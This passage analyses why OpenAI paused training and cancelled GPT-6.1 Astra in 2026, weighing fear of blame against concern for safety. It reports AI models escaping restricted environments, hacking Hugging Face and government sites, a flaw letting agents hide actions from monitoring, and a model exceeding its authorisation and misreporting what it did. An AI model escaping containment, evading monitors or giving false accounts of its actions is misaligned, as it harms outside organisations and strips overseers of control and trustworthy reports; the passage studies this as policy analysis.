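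An extension in January would be a harder test. Investors have already accepted a six-week delay, but a second one would make them ask what had gone wrong.

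## OpenAI's training pauses and cancelled release in 2026

Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay in November 2026, but incidents did prompt OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year. OpenAI halted training after its models broke out of restricted test and training environments. A few days after announcing the second halt, it cancelled a model it had planned to release in October. If the inaction effect applies to AI companies, it should appear in this case, because a company that changes nothing after a public failure looks negligent.

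### July to November

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, to look for material that would help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The company later deactivated the other, according to Fortune (2026).

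OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra was not involved in the July break-in, but OpenAI paused all internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

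On 18 August, OpenAI described a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models that week, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

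Then an internal research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates this to 20 September, citing OpenAI's incident report. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, probably by mistake. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. Hours later, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), it said it had paused training of its latest models. On 28 September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

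GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The research group Epoch AI found it roughly level with Anthropic's best public model (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

| When | What stopped | For how long | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July, after the break-in** | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied | OpenAI reviewed each kind of work |
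| **7 August** | Internal work on Astra below the new security standard | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August | Staff moved the work to more secure systems |
| **Announced 18 August** | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI strengthened its research systems and extended monitoring |
| **Announced 18 August** | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given | Smaller runs had to yield more evidence of good behaviour |
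| **Announced 25 September** | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Until 1 October | OpenAI cut training off from the internet and fixed flaws |
| **28 September** | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | A later model took its place |

The August posts say "we" throughout and name no executive or committee, so outsiders can't tell who took these decisions.

The September halt lasted between six and eleven days, depending on whether it is counted from the escape or the announcement. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so anyone following the news could have thought the halt had lasted four weeks. The public apparently learned of the two-week August pause only after it had ended. Investors and customers therefore had little chance to object to either pause based on its actual length.

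OpenAI also judged for itself when to restart. It had promised in September to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. To test these safeguards, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws the agents found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked this.

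One of the August changes is a stopping rule. If monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Unlike in the Challenger debate, the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to continue. An engineer who stops a run is following instructions and has little to explain afterwards. But the rule applies to individual runs and doesn't cover decisions to halt a whole programme or cancel a launch.

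### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the company has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". The Associated Press reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Jain as saying that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together, because a user may not find out about an unauthorised action if the model gives a false account of it.

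*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had been due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help. Still, cancelling it probably did little harm to OpenAI or the public. Customers could go on using GPT-6 Astra, which was 25 days old and had done better in both evaluations, and its next replacement arrived within about seven weeks. In the threshold model's first example, a good substitute that reduced the loss due to waiting from 5 to 1 would lower the right threshold from 5% to 1%.

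The cancellation is unusual among the decisions discussed so far because OpenAI acted on its own tests, before GPT-6.1 Astra had caused any public embarrassment. Google stopped Gemini's images of people after public ridicule, and Boeing's MAX kept flying until a second crash. But OpenAI was already under close scrutiny. It had announced the training halt three days earlier, and Young (2026), in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*, reported the cancellation together with an apology for how the company had responded to breaches of Australian government systems. The next day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting on AI, and Altman was due to address the company's annual developer conference.

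### Who objected

The scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed it as a small step, asked for government-led regulation, and added that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also acknowledged that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. The scientists therefore praised the decision without knowing whether the delay was needed, and they had nothing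 to lose from it themselves.

Helen Toner, who helped dismiss Altman in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She gave Altman more credit for pausing than OpenAI's staff had given her for dismissing him.

President Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI, but he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said. In Condon's account, Trump was ruling out a crackdown of his own rather than responding to OpenAI's pause. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said only that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

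Investors' reactions are hard to observe because OpenAI's shares, unlike Alphabet's, which fell, don't trade publicly. Demand from customers exceeded what OpenAI could supply. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough capacity for existing subscribers using Astra, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A short delay does less harm to a company with more customers than it can serve than to one that is losing customers.

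On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Unlike most people who lose from a delay, these plaintiffs named the companies they held responsible. The suit evidently didn't deter OpenAI from halting training a second time a week later. It concerned an alleged agreement, and competition law generally leaves a company free to slow down on its own.

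Most of the blame on record was for the incidents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring". According to Fortune (2026), it emerged in early September that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In these months a harmful release or test was easy to trace to OpenAI, and many of the people who blamed it for the incidents approved when it paused.

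### The three dismissed researchers

On 9 October, less than two weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

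OpenAI had a legitimate reason to control this kind of information, since details of an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. It also needed outside evaluators, who can't do much if employees are afraid to talk to them. The messages, and how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material for other purposes, would show which account is closer to the truth, but neither is public.

Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals could make employees more cautious about reporting problems, as the three researchers warned its safety committee. Allan McDonald's demotion at Thiokol shows that a company can accept the case for safety and still punish the person who takes it outside the company. OpenAI said it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers raised, so its leaders will hear fewer reasons to stop if researchers become less willing to speak up.

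### What the dates can explain

Both training halts followed escapes, as the inaction effect predicts. But an escape is also evidence that the safeguards are weaker than people thought. Suppose an escape raises the estimated chance of serious harm from 3% to 10%, and pausing is justified above 5%. Someone who cared only about the public, and not about blame, would pause training after the escape but not before.

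Fear of blame should lead to a pause when outsiders learn of a failure, while concern about the danger should lead to one when insiders learn of it. OpenAI announced the September halt five days after the escape and only hours after it had disclosed the incidents on government websites. The danger was probably the reason if staff had already stopped training on 20 September, but publicity becomes a more likely reason if they stopped on 25 September. OpenAI's internal records would settle this. The German wiki incident is slight evidence against the inaction effect, because OpenAI announced no new halt in the two weeks after it became public.

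TechSpot notes that OpenAI never said when the slowdown began. But if the two-week pause had finished by 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level. The July break-in is therefore the most likely trigger, although the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The Preparedness Framework better explains the separate pause in work on Astra, because Forlini reports that it had already committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that pause, and was already rewriting the framework.

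The idea that OpenAI paused because it expected regulation fits the dates poorly. TechSpot wonders whether a threat that Senator Bernie Sanders posted on 10 August influenced the slowdown, but OpenAI had restricted work on Astra three days earlier, and the two-week pause had probably begun too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that members of Congress were also stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, which might have encouraged OpenAI to publicise its caution. But Trump had ruled out a crackdown by late September, and OpenAI still halted training and cancelled a model. The case for this explanation would be stronger if OpenAI became less willing to pause whenever a bill failed.

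A shortage of computing power could partly explain the September pause. Pausing training frees processors to serve customers, and OpenAI had stopped taking new Pro subscribers about two weeks earlier. A shortage explains the August pause less well, because Astra was not yet on sale. The new safeguards also used computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to what the monitored models needed. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra could not recover what the company had already spent on training it. Usage records would show whether the freed processors went to customers or to security tests.

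Rivals' behaviour explains the release of GPT-6 Astra at least as well as it explains the pauses. OpenAI was not copying Anthropic when it paused on 18 August, because Anthropic had said four days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic did not reveal a temporary pause in some of its own training until early September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in the same week as its rivals' launches. By the second halt, Amodei had called for a slowdown and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed him, so OpenAI was less at risk of being the only company to pause wrongly. Altman had told staff earlier that month that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with other companies but that they could be hard to persuade. He had also written in August that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime",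 but a long pause while every rival kept training would be much better evidence that he meant it.

The timing of most of OpenAI's decisions is consistent with sincere concern. It cancelled the release after bad test results, for example, though that model had caused no known harm. But sincere concern is hard to distinguish from self-interest, because OpenAI needs to keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and also that more of its researchers would leave if it didn't pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. If employees sincerely fear a model, a chief executive who doesn't share their fear still has a selfish reason not to release the model.

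Fear for the public and fear of blame probably both contributed to the training halts. The cancellation is better evidence of concern about the danger itself, at least among the staff who ran the tests. None of these decisions shows what OpenAI would do if caution meant a delay of several months. The closest test would be a serious warning known only to insiders, when the company had no newer model to sell and its rivals were pulling ahead.

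### Proposals to share the blame

If rivals paused too, an executive would lose less by pausing. If the personal loss from delay in the threshold model fell from 2 to 0.5, for example, the executive's threshold would fall from 20% to 0.5/(0.25 × 40), or 5%.

In an open letter on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. With so many signatories, no single employee risked much by signing, and an executive who later paused could tell investors that the staff had asked for it. But the letter did not commit any company to slowing down. Axios noted in August that AI companies had settled on the milder word "pacing" and that none of them was stopping.

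On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal, which The Next Web describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and would revise those limits over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going beyond a limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. An executive who stopped at a limit would be keeping a promise, as under Anthropic's 2023 policy, but in this case rival companies would have made the same promise.

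Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity on the same text, so a limit would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below without proof of safeguards.

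Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports part of his objection. OpenAI withheld the model because it exceeded its authority and misreported its actions, faults that would not necessarily show in how well it predicted text. Perplexity is at best an indirect measure of danger, whereas the boundary in Pfizer's torcetrapib trial worked because it counted deaths, which were the harm itself.

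A shared limit could also spread the blame for a harmful release. If a company stayed within the limit and its model then caused a disaster, the executive could say that the whole industry had accepted that limit. Suppose this cut the chance of personal blame from 25% to 10%. With the loss from delay still at 0.5, the threshold would rise from 5% to 0.5/(0.1 × 40), or 12.5%. Companies would therefore need to remain responsible for harm even after complying with the limit.

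Any agreement of this kind raises the same problem as the subscribers' lawsuit. A company is legally safest when it pauses alone, but that is also when its leaders have the most to lose. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety without breaking competition law, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026).

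Regulators could issue guidance confirming that companies may share information about escapes or compare safety tests, as long as they don't also discuss prices or launch dates. This would help less with a joint pause, because an agreement to hold back products is close to what competition law exists to prevent. Guidance also wouldn't stop subscribers from suing. A waiver could give companies firmer protection, but they could misuse it to delay competition that had nothing to do with safety. If the government approved each joint pause for a fixed period and published the reasons, companies would have less room to misuse the waiver, and officials would share the blame if the pause proved unnecessary.
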